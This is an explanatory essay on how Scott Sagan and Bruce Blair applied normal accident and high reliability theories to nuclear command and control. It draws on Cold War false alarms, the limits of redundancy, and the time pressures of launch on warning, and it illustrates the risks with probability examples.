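# Organizational accident theory of nuclear command: Scott Sagan and Bruce Blair

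## What is a normal accident, and why might nuclear forces have one?

An accidental nuclear war is one that starts from a false warning, a malfunction or an unauthorized act. Two American books published in 1993 were about the organizations and equipment through which leaders control nuclear weapons, whereas much of Cold War strategy dealt with how leaders might choose to fight.

In *The Limits of Safety*, Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, asked whether any organization that handles a hazardous technology can be run well enough to nearly eliminate serious accidents. He drew on formerly classified US archives. In *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War*, Bruce Blair asked how a country's launch posture affects the risk of error, especially when the country prepares for launch on warning, which means firing missiles after sensors report an attack but before enemy warheads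 arrive. Blair, a former missile launch officer, drew on conversations with US and Russian experts, some of whom had stood launch duty on the Soviet side. The two questions can have different answers, because even a superbly run force might have too little time to catch a mistake.

Sagan and Blair both wrote about nuclear command and control, meaning the people, procedures, sensors and communications through which leaders learn of an attack and order or withhold nuclear use. In the American system, satellites and radars detect what may be missiles. Staff at a Colorado warning center run by NORAD, a joint US-Canadian command, judge whether the signals amount to an attack and alert the Pentagon and the headquarters of the nuclear forces. Senior officers brief the president, who alone can order nuclear use. If the order comes, command posts send it out in coded form, and launch crews check the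 code and fire. A NORAD alert also sets off routine steps to protect the forces and their commanders before the president has decided anything. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* describes one such step, an airborne command post taxiing into position for an emergency takeoff.

Governments demand that everyone along this path make sure the weapons always work when ordered, at any hour and even after a devastating first blow, and never go off or get used otherwise. Sagan credits the political scientist Peter Feaver with naming this the always/never dilemma. The usual ways of meeting one demand make the other harder to meet. Keeping more bombers armed and ready helps ensure that weapons are available when ordered, but it also creates more chances for accidents. Extra locks and confirmations, which help prevent accidents and unauthorized use, may stop a legitimate order from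 getting through.

### Perrow's theory

Sagan took the pessimistic half of his framework from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who began working on accidents after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. In the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow counts four failures there. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could have handled any one of them alone, but together the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made things worse, and over half the core melted. About two hours in, someone who had just arrived saw what was wrong, which saved the rest of the core.

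Perrow called this a normal accident. He compared such accidents to dying, which is normal even though each of us does it only once, so "normal" does not mean frequent. His claim, now known as normal accident theory, is that systems with two particular properties will have serious accidents however well people run them. In *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012), Perrow excluded Chernobyl, Bhopal, the *Exxon Valdez* and Fukushima because in each case managers had failed in ordinary, avoidable ways. By the same standard, a nuclear weapons accident caused by a careless bomber crew would not support his theory, which needs failures that happened although everybody was trying hard to prevent them.

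Interactive complexity means that a system's parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can readily see. An assembly line has little of it, since a breakdown halfway along does not interact unexpectedly with one near the end. A university has a lot because its courses, staff, students and departments constantly affect each other, which is part of its purpose.

One nuclear example is the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, a set of giant radars that the US Air Force began operating in 1960. Ray, in the official *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, reports that planners had asked for a system that would ignore meteors and atmospheric effects. On 5 October 1960, days after the first station opened at Thule in Greenland, the rising moon set off the highest level of alarm in Colorado. Staff there treated it as false because the computers had predicted no points of impact. After that,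 the people looking after the system unknowingly caused false reports by driving vehicles near the radar reflectors and by using signal generators to maintain the receivers.

A system is tightly coupled when its steps follow one another so quickly and rigidly that errors spread before anyone can stop them. A university is loosely coupled because someone can stand in for an absent teacher and a dean can reverse a bad decision the next week. A dam is tightly coupled. Engineers can usually understand what broke, but they may have no way to isolate the broken part or hold back the water while they think. Nuclear warning is tightly coupled because the flight time of enemy missiles limits the time to respond. If the plan is to launch on warning, assessment, briefing, decision and transmission must happen in that order before the warheads land. Blair's argument centers on how few minutes this leaves.

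A system can have either property without the other, but Perrow worried about systems that have both. In these systems, a small failure has unexpected effects, and there is no time to work out what is happening. He placed military early warning and nuclear weapons accidents in this category, along with nuclear power plants, though critics have complained that he never defined the two properties precisely enough to classify whole industries by them.

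The combination also makes it hard to decide who should be in charge. When parts interact in unforeseen ways, the operator on the spot is most likely to work out what is happening and needs the freedom to act. But when steps follow quickly in a fixed order, only people at the top can see the whole system, and they need to control it. Perrow thought it difficult, perhaps impossible, to organize a system both ways at once. In nuclear forces, for example, the radar crew in Greenland is well placed to suspect that an echo is the moon, but no government wants a radar crew, still less a missile crew, deciding for itself whether a war has begun. Perrow found that designers of risky systems tended to err toward centralization, and he saw no remedy short of a massive redesign that would bring a similarly large loss of efficiency.

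Perrow argued that catastrophes are rare because an accident needs a good deal of further bad luck to become one. After a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the US government calculated that American plants had had 17 releases with similar potential in 20 years. None of them combined the wrong wind, a sleeping population nearby and a lack of warning. If he was right, a record without catastrophes is weak evidence of how safe a system is, and close calls, events that could have led to disaster but did not, are better evidence.

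### High reliability theory

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues started instead from the observation that some organizations run dangerous technology for years with hardly any serious accidents. High reliability theory, which La Porte and Paula Consolini set out in a 1991 article, is the claim that good design and management can make hazardous organizations almost free of serious accidents. Its evidence, according to Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, came from two aircraft carriers, US air traffic control, electricity grid management and fire-fighting teams. The theory does not depend on people being especially rational. It assumes that a properly designed organization can make up for the known frailties of its members, an assumption Sagan describes as plausible in a passage quoted in the essay *High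 reliability organizations*.

High reliability theorists also have a reply to Perrow's problem about authority. If a strong culture and constant training give everyone the same priorities, leaders can let the person at the console act alone, because that person will do roughly what the leaders would have wanted. Sagan grouped the conditions for high reliability into four categories, and normal accident theorists have an objection to each.

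| Condition for high reliability | Normal-accident objection |
|---|---|
| Leaders put safety first | Leaders also want output and readiness, and the units below them have interests of their own. Nuclear commanders must deliver "always" as well as "never". |
| Redundancy: backup parts, people or channels meant to work when the first one fails | Backups add complexity, may fail from the same cause as the thing they back up, and encourage people to take risks. |
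| Decentralized authority, with a strong culture and training | Tight coupling calls for central control, and nobody can train for an interaction that nobody has foreseen. |
| Learning from error | Investigators often have a stake in the result. They blame the operator, or draw the wrong lesson. |

The objection about learning rests on logic as well as suspicion of investigators. An inquiry may find conditions A and B at the scene of an accident and blame them, but people rarely check the plants that had A and B and no accident, so they may miss a condition C that made the difference. Still, organizations do learn. The Air Force changed the radar system so that moon echoes no longer reached the computer, fitted suppression kits to the vehicles and moved the signal generators into screened rooms. By Ray's account, each fix worked. These were favorable cases, however, because the faults appeared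 early and did no damage. Organizations get no such practice with a fault that appears only once, in a crisis.

The two theories disagree most directly about redundancy, which high reliability theorists regard as a main source of safety and Perrow regarded as a possible source of accidents. The arithmetic in favor of redundancy is strong. If communication lines fail independently, each with probability *p* on a given night, then *n* lines all fail together with probability *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. If each line failed one night in a thousand, to use an invented figure, two lines would fail together one night in a million, and three lines one night in a billion.

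This reasoning holds only if the safeguards are independent. In a common-mode failure, one cause disables or misleads several supposedly independent safeguards at once. If all the lines pass through a single relay station that fails with probability *c*, the chance of losing every line is about *c* + *p*<sup>*n*</sup>, and adding more lines cannot bring it below *c*. The space shuttle *Challenger* had a second O-ring to back up the first, but Leveson and colleagues point out that the failure of the first led the second to fail. They add that trust in the backup had helped persuade managers to launch in cold weather.

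### The communications failure of November 1961

Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the US Air Force's nuclear bombers and long-range missiles, had a common-mode failure of this kind on 24 November 1961. Fryklund (1962) reported it four months later in *4-Minute Nightmare*, in the *Washington Star*. At about five in the morning, lights on a board at SAC's underground headquarters near Omaha indicated a fault in the warning radars. Officers tried to reach the air defense headquarters in Colorado Springs and found the lines dead. They knew that an enemy might well begin by destroying the radars, and that the circuits were duplicated, some of them in triplicate, so in theory an innocent fault could not cut everything off at once. But there was no intelligence of Soviet preparations for a strike, even though the Berlin crisis was at its height.

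Without waiting for an explanation, General Thomas Power, SAC's commander, ordered all bombers on alert to move to the runways and be ready to take off. The lines came back after just over four minutes. Power let the bombers finish moving as a precaution, then returned them to routine alert.

The backup lines all ran through one point. Phillips, who follows Sagan's book where accounts differ, says in *20 Mishaps That Might Have Started Accidental Nuclear War* that this was a relay station in Colorado where a motor had overheated. Chiles (2014), in *DEFCON Diaries*, instead blames a telephone technician's error, and in 1962 the Pentagon declined to make the exact cause public. The cause hardly matters here, because the relay station's failure cut every line in either case.

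The engineers had taken care to put a great deal of redundancy into the long Arctic stretch. Ray describes two separate routes from each radar station to Colorado Springs. Thule had a submarine cable and a radio link by way of Baffin Island, though the radio link had become fully operational only ten weeks before the failure. But the warning data then had to go on from Colorado Springs to Omaha, and the supposedly separate lines on that leg shared a station. The redundancy in the Arctic could not help with a fault there.

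We can illustrate how this affected the officers' reasoning with some more invented numbers. Suppose they put the chance of a Soviet attack that morning at one in 100,000, and suppose an attack would certainly have cut the lines. If they think the chance of losing every line innocently is one in a million, they should conclude from the silence that an attack is ten times as likely as a fault. If they know that the lines share a relay station that fails one night in 10,000, they should conclude that a fault is about ten times as likely as an attack. Because the officers believed in the backups, a broken relay looked like evidence of war. This is worse than a safeguard that simply fails, and high reliability theorists have more trouble answering this point than any other part of the argument.

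According to Phillips, SAC made radio contact with a B-52 bomber circling near Thule, whose crew reached the radar stations and could report that there had been no attack. The bomber's radio did not depend on the relay station in Colorado, so it provided an independent backup, and it worked. Fryklund also emphasized the remaining safeguards. Even if Power had sent the bombers up, they would have turned back unless they received a further order. However, a reader who said he had been a technician at Plattsburgh Air Force Base told Phillips decades later that the order first arrived there as the highest level of alert, on which crews were to fly straight to their targets, and that a correction came before anyone took off. This is one person's memory with no document to support it, so it is weak evidence.

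SAC had separated the lines by the time the story came out. Until then, SAC and the Pentagon had kept the incident secret, partly so that no enemy could exploit the fault and partly because officials feared the public would conclude that an error had brought the country to the brink of war.

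## What did Scott Sagan find in the records of US nuclear forces?

Sagan was fairly optimistic when he began his research, but he later revised three of his beliefs. According to *Limites da Segurança*, a set of lecture slides on his book from São Paulo State University, he had thought that a serious American nuclear accident was unlikely, that redundancy protected complex systems well enough and that organizations learned by trial and error.

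Sagan studied US nuclear command because it ought to be one of the best cases for high reliability theory, and therefore a hard test for normal accident theory. Nobody had ever set off a nuclear weapon by accident. American leaders gave the prevention of accidental war a very high priority, and SAC had ample money. Its people lived somewhat apart from civilian life, under strict discipline and constant training. Sagan reasoned that if safety problems were common even there, they were probably worse elsewhere. According to the companion slides *Origens dos acidentes*, he identified times and places where the two theories' predictions differed, then searched the records for trouble there.

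Perrow's main claim is about people who try hard and fail anyway. Sagan added to the theory by arguing that members of an organization often want different things. In Sagan and Waltz's *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, he points out that weapon operators have different interests from their commanders, and field units from their headquarters. Borrie's *A Limit to Safety* (2014) gives an example from the 1970s, when the Air Force resisted extra safety devices for its warheads because it wanted to spend the money on new weapons.

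These interests also affect what people report. People may be punished for admitting mistakes, so strict discipline, which high reliability theorists count as an asset, can lead them to hide errors. Secrecy then keeps outsiders from noticing the errors.

### The alert of October 1962

At the start of the Cuban missile crisis, US forces went to DEFCON 3, the middle of five readiness levels. At Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, crews began fitting nuclear warheads to intercontinental missiles. They left one Atlas missile unarmed because it was due for a test flight that week. At 4 a.m. on 26 October, the base launched it without further orders from Washington. Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) quotes Sagan's account. Phillips calls the missile a Titan, but Sagan calls it an Atlas.

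This case bears on whether it is enough for leaders to put safety first, as they were certainly trying to do. *Operation Falling Leaves* (Kelly 2012) quotes Sagan's report that the Pentagon postponed another launch, planned for 24 October, because the rocket would have flown over Cuba. But nobody in Washington thought of the California test, and the base kept to its schedule, which is good evidence of a lapse in central control. Soviet observers who knew that Vandenberg was arming its missiles could not have known that this one carried no warhead. However, there is no sign that they saw the launch, and Moscow had no early warning satellite in orbit at the time, so it is weak evidence that war was near.

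At around midnight on 25 October, a guard at an air defense center in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure climbing the fence. He shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases in the area. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm wrongly, so it sounded the klaxon ordering nuclear-armed F-106A interceptors to take off. Each interceptor had a single pilot, and Sagan says in Racket's *The Duluth, Minnesota, Bear That Could've Started Nuclear War* that the pilot's training and determination were the only safeguards against the weapon's use.

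The intruder was a bear, but the pilots knew there would be no practice alerts during DEFCON 3, so they believed that war had begun. They were starting down the runway when Volk Field learned from Duluth that there had been a mistake, and someone raced out in a car and signaled them to stop.

The pilots responded as they had been trained to, which was part of the danger. They knew no drills were being held, so they ruled out the most likely innocent explanation for the alarm. SAC's officers had made a similar inference in 1961 because they trusted their duplicate telephone lines. Nobody would have thought to rehearse this combination of a bear, a wiring fault and a crisis. Still, the interceptors' job was to shoot down bombers over North America, and several more things would have had to go wrong before anyone attacked the Soviet Union.

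### The radars facing Cuba

The big warning radars faced north, so the Air Force hurriedly turned three others toward Cuba. The best was at Moorestown, New Jersey, with backups at Laredo, Texas, and Thomasville, Alabama. Sagan read the log books and unit histories, interviewed participants, and found at least three false warnings. The official after-action reports mentioned no serious false warnings, and one recommended setting the system up again in any future crisis. If he had relied on those reports alone, he would have recorded a success for high reliability theory.

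On the afternoon of 26 October, a Titan II missile on a test flight from Florida appeared on the radar screens at Moorestown, where the crew had no notice of the launch. They took a few tense minutes to establish that it was heading away from the United States. The Air Force then arranged for radar crews to be told about test launches in advance, and Sagan credited it with learning quickly.

Two days later, just before 9 a.m. on 28 October, operators at Moorestown reported by telephone that a missile from Cuba would land 18 miles west of Tampa at 9:02. They had been running a test tape that simulated such a launch when a satellite came over the horizon, and they confused the two. NORAD alerted its whole network. There was no explosion at 9:02, and the operators then explained their mistake. Phillips, who follows Sagan's book, and the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Attack on Tampa* both place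 this alarm at Moorestown, though at least one later account places it in Alabama.

The new notification procedure did not help because it covered only missiles. Radar crews normally heard about satellites from a separate unit, which had been busy with other work since the crisis began. The backup radars were not working. A high reliability theorist could therefore say that too little redundancy caused the morning's trouble.

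The Laredo radar had only just begun operating when, at 5:26 p.m., its crew mistook a satellite for two missiles over Georgia. NORAD thought the report came from Moorestown, and so gave it more weight. Moorestown did not correct the error. The extra radar had produced a false warning, which was more believable because NORAD attributed it to a better radar. NORAD discounted the report only after no missile hit, a check that would come too late for a country planning to launch on warning.

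### The bomber at Thule

By 1968 the US had three ways to find out whether the warning radar at Thule, Greenland, had survived an attack. Headquarters could call it by radio. A "bomb alarm" near the base would send a red signal if it detected the flash of a nuclear explosion. And a B-52 bomber carrying nuclear weapons circled nearby and could relay messages, as another B-52 had done during the 1961 communications failure.

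On 21 January 1968 a fire broke out aboard a US bomber carrying nuclear weapons. The pilot tried to reach the base at Thule, but the crew had to bail out before they could tell Strategic Air Command what was happening. The empty plane flew over Thule and crashed on the ice seven miles offshore. The high explosive in its bombs went off but did not cause a nuclear explosion. Designers could not guarantee that outcome with the bombs of that time.

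If there had been a nuclear explosion near Thule, the bomb alarm would have shown red and both radio links would have gone dead, just as they would have after a Soviet strike on the radar. Officers in Washington would have had no reason to suspect an American bomber, because the flight map the president had approved showed no route near there.

None of this happened, so the case is a thought experiment built on a real accident, and nobody can say how close the bombs came to a nuclear yield. But the case shows a common-mode failure before one occurred. A single explosion could have misled all three channels, and the third had brought the explosives to the site. SAC ended its airborne alert flights the next day, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*.

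### NORAD's false warnings of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a full-scale Soviet missile attack. Ten fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not on board. Within six minutes, officers had checked with the warning satellites and radars, which had detected nothing. Software for simulating an attack during computer tests had somehow reached the live displays, according to the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012). NORAD could not reproduce the failure. Its officers had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but their superiors had refused for lack of funds, despite the command's high priority.

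In a well-known story from Robert Gates's memoirs, President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, learned of this supposed attack by telephone at three in the morning. Phillips puts the false display at 8:50 a.m., so the story may belong to another night. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes a false alarm in the early hours of 3 October 1979, and there was another on 3 June 1980.

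An official memo written after the November alarm, and later published by the National Security Archive, asserted that the possibility of another such incident "has been eliminated". Technicians could no longer connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned.

A 46-cent chip caused the alarm of 3 June by putting 2s in place of zeros in routine messages about the number of missiles detected. SAC's count jumped to 200, and within two minutes its bomber crews had orders to start their engines, according to a chronology at the National Security Archive. The Pentagon's screen stayed clear for twelve minutes, then showed 200 missiles, and soon 220 that had supposedly already landed. Staff called off the alert because the sensors showed nothing and the numbers made no sense. On 6 June, while NORAD was running its computers to find the fault, the error recurred and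 SAC's crews went to their bombers again.

This is mixed evidence of learning. No fighters took off in June, and NORAD finally got its separate test computer. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter frankly that some unrelated malfunction might cause another false alert. But Sagan objected that officials kept blaming a chip or a tape, when the underlying problem was a design that let one fault display false attacks at several command posts. The GAO, Congress's auditor, reported in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) that false events were still occurring.

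GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) blamed the NORAD alarms on poor management and unsuitable computers. It noted that the Air Force had accepted the deficient system in September 1979, after earlier recommendations had led to no change. This explanation is a problem for Perrow, whose theory excluded accidents that ordinary good management would have prevented. By that standard, the alarms mainly support Sagan's political addition to the theory, since people had known about the problem and had reasons to put off fixing it.

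### Can more guards make a site less safe?

Sagan returned to the subject of redundancy after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when experts were urging Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), he argued that adding guards could backfire in three ways. One new guard who secretly works for the terrorists may defeat the whole force, an example of common-mode failure. Guards may also shirk because others are on watch. And managers may overcompensate, taking more risks because they feel better protected.

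Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that guards are unlike spare machine parts, since they affect one another's work. He even added mechanisms of his own, such as exhausted staff and hurried background checks. But he showed that Sagan's illustration of shirking depended heavily on an arbitrary assumption. If each of *n* guards independently stops an attack with probability *e*, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Sagan started *e* at 75% and subtracted 15 percentage points for every added guard. Bunn multiplied it by 0.85 instead. The formula then gives these chances of stopping an attack:

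| Guards | Sagan: subtract 15 points | Bunn: multiply by 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

No public data showed which curve was closer to the truth. Bunn thought the collapse to zero implausible, given how many sites employ large guard forces, and he argued that adding guards could also improve security. Guards who expect to be outgunned may run away, so a larger force might be more willing to fight. A larger force can also assign two people to every critical job and so withstand one traitor. He suggested measuring the effect in the mock attacks that American facilities already hold.

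In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) tested Sagan's three mechanisms in a computer simulation and found support for two of them. Common-mode failure made the system backfire. Shirking made it inefficient and worsened the common-mode problem. Overcompensation did not make the system backfire on its own, but it left the system more exposed to common-mode failure. Because the simulation was built on Sagan's hypotheses, it can show that they are consistent with one another, but not how strong the effects are at a real site. The results fit the nuclear cases, where redundancy did the most harm when the backups shared a weakness and people trusted them too much.

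### Does a close call show luck or a system that worked?

Every alarm in Sagan's book ended without a war, so a defender of the system can count each as a success. Leveson and colleagues say the incidents he collected could show either that the United States was lucky or that its system was well defended. Sagan called this problem a catch-22, because the more near-accidents he found, the more often the safeguards had apparently worked.

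Suppose dangerous alarms occur *r* times a year and each leads to war with probability *q*, so the annual risk is about *rq*. If a historian finds ten times as many alarms in the archives, our estimate of *r* rises tenfold. But none of the new alarms led to war either, so the highest plausible value of *q* falls by about the same factor, and the limit on the annual risk hardly changes. Counting close calls therefore cannot settle the argument, and we have to look at what stopped each one.

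In November 1979, officers compared the false display with independent sensors, as the system's designers intended, and reached the right conclusion in six minutes, so the system appears to have worked. A commentary in Warrior Maven adds that, according to the 1980 Senate inquiry into the false alerts, the warning staff had never convened a Missile Attack Conference, the step beyond the threat assessment held that day. Luck seems to have mattered more at Volk Field, where the last barrier was someone with a car, and at Thule, where it was the behavior of explosives that nobody could guarantee. Sagan's evidence therefore seems strongest in showing that unforeseen routes to disaster existed, and weaker in showing how often any of them would have led to war.

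Todd La Porte complained in "A Strawman Speaks Up", his reply in a 1994 journal symposium on the book, that Sagan had misrepresented his group's work. The group had described how a few organizations achieved unusually good records, and had not promised that anyone who copied them would avoid accidents. Sagan's answer, "Toward a Political Theory of Organizational Reliability", emphasized interests and power. If La Porte is right, Sagan refuted a stronger theory than anyone had held, but his evidence still counts against officials who insisted that nuclear forces were safe.

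Leveson and colleagues criticize both Perrow's theory and high reliability theory. Perrow predicted that complex, tightly coupled industries would have more accidents, but airlines have very few, and mining, which he rated as loosely coupled, has always been dangerous. He admitted that he might have inferred how tightly coupled an industry was from how often it had accidents, which would make the argument circular. High reliability theorists cite air traffic control as a tightly coupled system that is safe, but engineers made it safe by loosening the coupling, for instance by keeping aircraft far apart.

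They think coupling is largely a design choice, and that removing a hazard usually works better than adding backups. The end of the airborne alert flights fits this view well, because it removed armed bombers from the sky over Thule, whereas a fourth communications channel would have left them there.

### What does the absence of war prove?

The Soviet Union became the second nuclear power when it tested its first bomb in 1949, and the 77 years since then have passed without a nuclear war. If the annual risk were a constant *p*, and each year were independent, the chance of 77 years without one would be (1 − *p*)<sup>77</sup>. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3.8%, so at the usual 95% confidence level, the record rules out only annual risks above that.

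The absence of nuclear war also does little to show which of the remaining risk estimates is right. The chance of 77 years without nuclear war is 46% if the annual risk is 1%, and 93% if it is 0.1%, so a tenfold reduction in risk only doubles the chance of the peace we have seen. These figures also rest on the crude assumption that the risk is the same every year. It surely rises in a crisis, and October 1962 may have carried more risk than whole decades since.

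Borrie makes the same point with Nassim Taleb's story of a turkey that grows more confident with each daily feeding until just before Thanksgiving. Sagan concluded that the burden of proof should fall on those who say nuclear weapons can be managed safely forever, and that they should not appeal to "a perfect safety record that never really existed". In a passage that the blogger Milan reproduces, he judged that the commands had done worse than the public knew but better than anyone should reasonably have expected.

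### Are Sagan's remedies too mild?

Sagan recommended better command and control, fewer offensive and battlefield weapons, serious study of past close calls and efforts to stop more countries from wanting the bomb. He rejected abolition as unworkable because a state could rearm in secret. Campbell Craig, a scholar of international relations, objected in 2012 that these measures were inadequate to the problem Sagan had identified. He argued that if every organization eventually fails, and states keep their weapons and their rivalries, an accidental war will come sooner or later.

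Craig also thought the remedies undermined each other. When the United States spends billions modernizing its arsenal, even for safety, other countries conclude that it plans to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely, and they have less reason to give up their own nuclear ambitions. He believed only a world government strong enough to prevent secret rearmament could end the danger.

Sagan's argument that war must come eventually fails if the annual risk falls fast enough. If the risk were 1% this year and shrank by 3% every year after that, the chance of a war ever happening would be about 28%. Steady improvement could therefore matter a great deal, though Sagan's findings about learning give little reason to expect it.

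Sagan went further in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* than Craig's summary suggests. He urged the United States and Russia to keep very small arsenals, store weapon components apart from the missiles and aircraft that would deliver them, and put civilian organizations in charge of the warheads. These steps would loosen the coupling directly, without waiting for a world government, which as an organization could also have accidents.

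## How could launch on warning start a war by mistake, according to Bruce Blair?

In November 1979, officers took six minutes to determine that the Soviet attack shown on their screens was not real. Bruce Blair argued that a country planning to launch on warning might not have that long to check a warning.

Blair served as a Minuteman launch officer from 1972 to 1974 and recalled rehearsing launch on warning a hundred times (National Security Archive, 2019). He later studied command and control for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, and the Pentagon classified one of his studies so highly that the Archive has never located a copy. Outsiders cannot check much of this evidence or much of what Russian launch officers told him, but declassified documents have since supported his account of how fragile American command was.

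### Why did planners come to depend on launch on warning?

In *Strategic Command and Control* (Brookings, 1985), Blair argued that strategists had spent 25 years asking how many missiles and bombers would survive a Soviet first strike, and had neglected the sensors, headquarters and radio links needed to use them. A submarine hidden in the Atlantic may survive any attack, but it cannot retaliate if nobody is left to send the order. *Mad Fiction* (Blair, 2014) describes a series of declassified American studies that all concluded that a small number of Soviet warheads could kill or cut off American leaders and destroy their means of ordering a launch.

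If that was right, neither side could count on being able to retaliate after an attack, although both told the public that deterrence rested on this ability. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara reportedly said in the early 1960s that the United States would never launch on warning while he held office, even if it had to build 10,000 Minuteman missiles so that enough would survive. By Blair's argument, the extra missiles would not have helped, because launching them would still have required orders from the same few vulnerable command posts.

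One solution was to send the launch order before the command posts were hit. White House planners had doubts about this in 1960 because missiles, unlike bombers, cannot be called back. But satellites that could detect a launch came into service in the early 1970s, and by the end of the decade the war plan included an option to fire before enemy warheads landed. General Lee Butler, who led the strategic forces as the Cold War ended, said planners had built "a construct that powerfully biased the president's decision process" toward using that option.

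Another was to let someone other than the president give the order. President Eisenhower granted senior commanders conditional authority to launch. Kennedy's advisers thought this invited an unauthorized launch, but Kennedy neither renewed the grant nor revoked it. General Power, who had sent the bombers to the runways in November 1961, believed he could order a launch if he lost contact with the president. According to Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, this kind of delegation lasted through Reagan's presidency and was rolled back at the end of the Cold War. Delegation makes a decapitating strike less attractive to an enemy, but it also lets a communications failure leave the decision to a general just when he knows least about what is happening.

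Blair also wrote that both sides came to prefer striking first in a crisis, while their leaders and communications were still intact, because planners doubted that any of these arrangements would work. The evidence for this claim is weaker. American war plans included a pre-emptive option from 1960, but that does not show that the United States preferred it, and Kennedy concluded in one of his last recorded remarks on nuclear strategy that pre-emption was "not possible for us".

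### How did Soviet control differ?

American presidents delegated launch authority, but Blair says Soviet leaders refused to give their generals any. They dug deep bunkers for themselves and built a system called Perimeter, nicknamed Dead Hand, to ensure retaliation if they died anyway. Blair called it automated, and RAND describes it as allowing a launch without real-time commands from national leaders. Others describe it as semi-automatic, with leaders switching it on in a crisis, sensors looking for nuclear explosions and lost communications, and a small crew in a bunker making the final decision to send the launch order.

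The crew greatly reduces the risk, since a person can hesitate when the readings look odd. Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, could also have made a mistaken launch less likely, because a leader who trusts it can wait to see whether warheads arrive. But RAND lists a false indication from the system among the ways a war could start by mistake.

Soviet planners did not at first consider launch on warning feasible because their early warning was too poor. Blair argued that it became central to their posture as the sensors improved. The National Security Archive cautions that Soviet nuclear strategy is largely undocumented, so the Soviet half of his argument relies heavily on his interviews.

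### How many minutes are there?

Missiles launched from Russian soil take about 30 minutes to reach the United States. Satellites detect their exhaust within seconds, and warning crews have three minutes from the first reports to give a preliminary judgment on whether North America is under attack. If they think it may be, officers connect the president with whichever advisers they can reach. The head of Strategic Command, SAC's successor, then explains the options, sometimes in as little as 30 seconds.

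Once the president has chosen, the Pentagon's war room checks his identity code and transmits an order shorter than a tweet. According to Blair's 2018 figures, as many as 400 missiles could leave their silos within five minutes of the president's decision, and submarines could begin firing after about 15 minutes.

After three minutes for assessment and five for launching, an attack by land-based missiles leaves about 22 minutes to find the president, brief him and let him think. Missiles from submarines off the coast can arrive in 12 to 15 minutes, which leaves four to seven. In practice, Blair expected the president to have between zero and 12 minutes, and he reported that in some high-threat situations aides would press for a decision in six minutes or less.

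Checking the warning uses up the same minutes. The big ground radars may not see a land-based missile until about ten minutes after launch, according to Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, distinguish between acting on one type of sensor and waiting for satellites and radars to agree. Their *Appendix and Supplement* gives best guesses of the time left for a decision, in minutes, which they took from earlier work by Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*:

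| Apparent attack | Acting on one type of sensor | Waiting for both |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles at the United States | 20 | 15 |
| Submarine missiles at the United States | 3 | 0 |
| Land-based missiles at Russia | 16 | 11 |
| Submarine missiles at Russia | 0 | 0 |

With so little time, people have to decide in advance most of what they will do. Blair called this "going to war by checklist", in a passage that Lewis (2007) reproduces in *Blair on Hair Trigger Alert*. Each person confirms that the previous step has happened and performs the next one. Launch crews compare codes to check that an order is authentic, but an order that a president gives because of a false alarm would pass this check, and the crews have no information about why he gave it. Five two-person crews control each group of 50 missiles, and Knight-Boyle notes that any two crews can launch them all, so a crew that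 refused would not achieve much.

Time pressure can also prevent the military from adopting a safeguard that everyone agrees is useful. Blair reports that a Pentagon investigation in the 1990s found that hackers could have taken over a radio transmitter that sends launch orders to submarines in the Atlantic. The Navy changed its procedures so that submarine crews would not immediately carry out an unexpected launch order. The Air Force's silo crews did not get the same protection, because in a real attack their missiles might have been destroyed during the delay.

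American warning crews had a good record of stopping alarms early. Between 1977 and 1983 they held from 43 to 255 initial conferences a year about possible missile launches, and at most two a year went on to a threat assessment. Blair acknowledged that even the worst American false alarms of the Cold War never reached the president. But none of these alarms came during a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis, and Blair thought the crews would judge the same signals differently under those conditions.

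### Why is a false alarm more dangerous in a crisis?

How far a leader should believe an alarm depends on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. If that prior probability is *p*, the sensors detect a real attack with probability *d*, and they raise a false alarm with probability *f* when there is no attack, then Bayes' rule gives

P(attack | alarm) = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Suppose, purely for illustration, that *d* is 95% and *f* is 0.1%. The probability of an attack then changes as follows:

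| | Before any alarm | After one alarm | After a second, independent sensor agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 47% |
| Crisis | 1 in 100 | 91% | 99.99% |

In calm times, a leader who receives one alarm should be almost sure that it is false. In a crisis, he would judge an attack very likely after the same alarm from the same equipment, so he can reason correctly and still start a war by mistake. If one cause always fools both sensors, a second alarm in calm times should leave his estimate of the chance of an attack at 0.1%, but a leader who wrongly believes the sensors are independent will put it at 47%.

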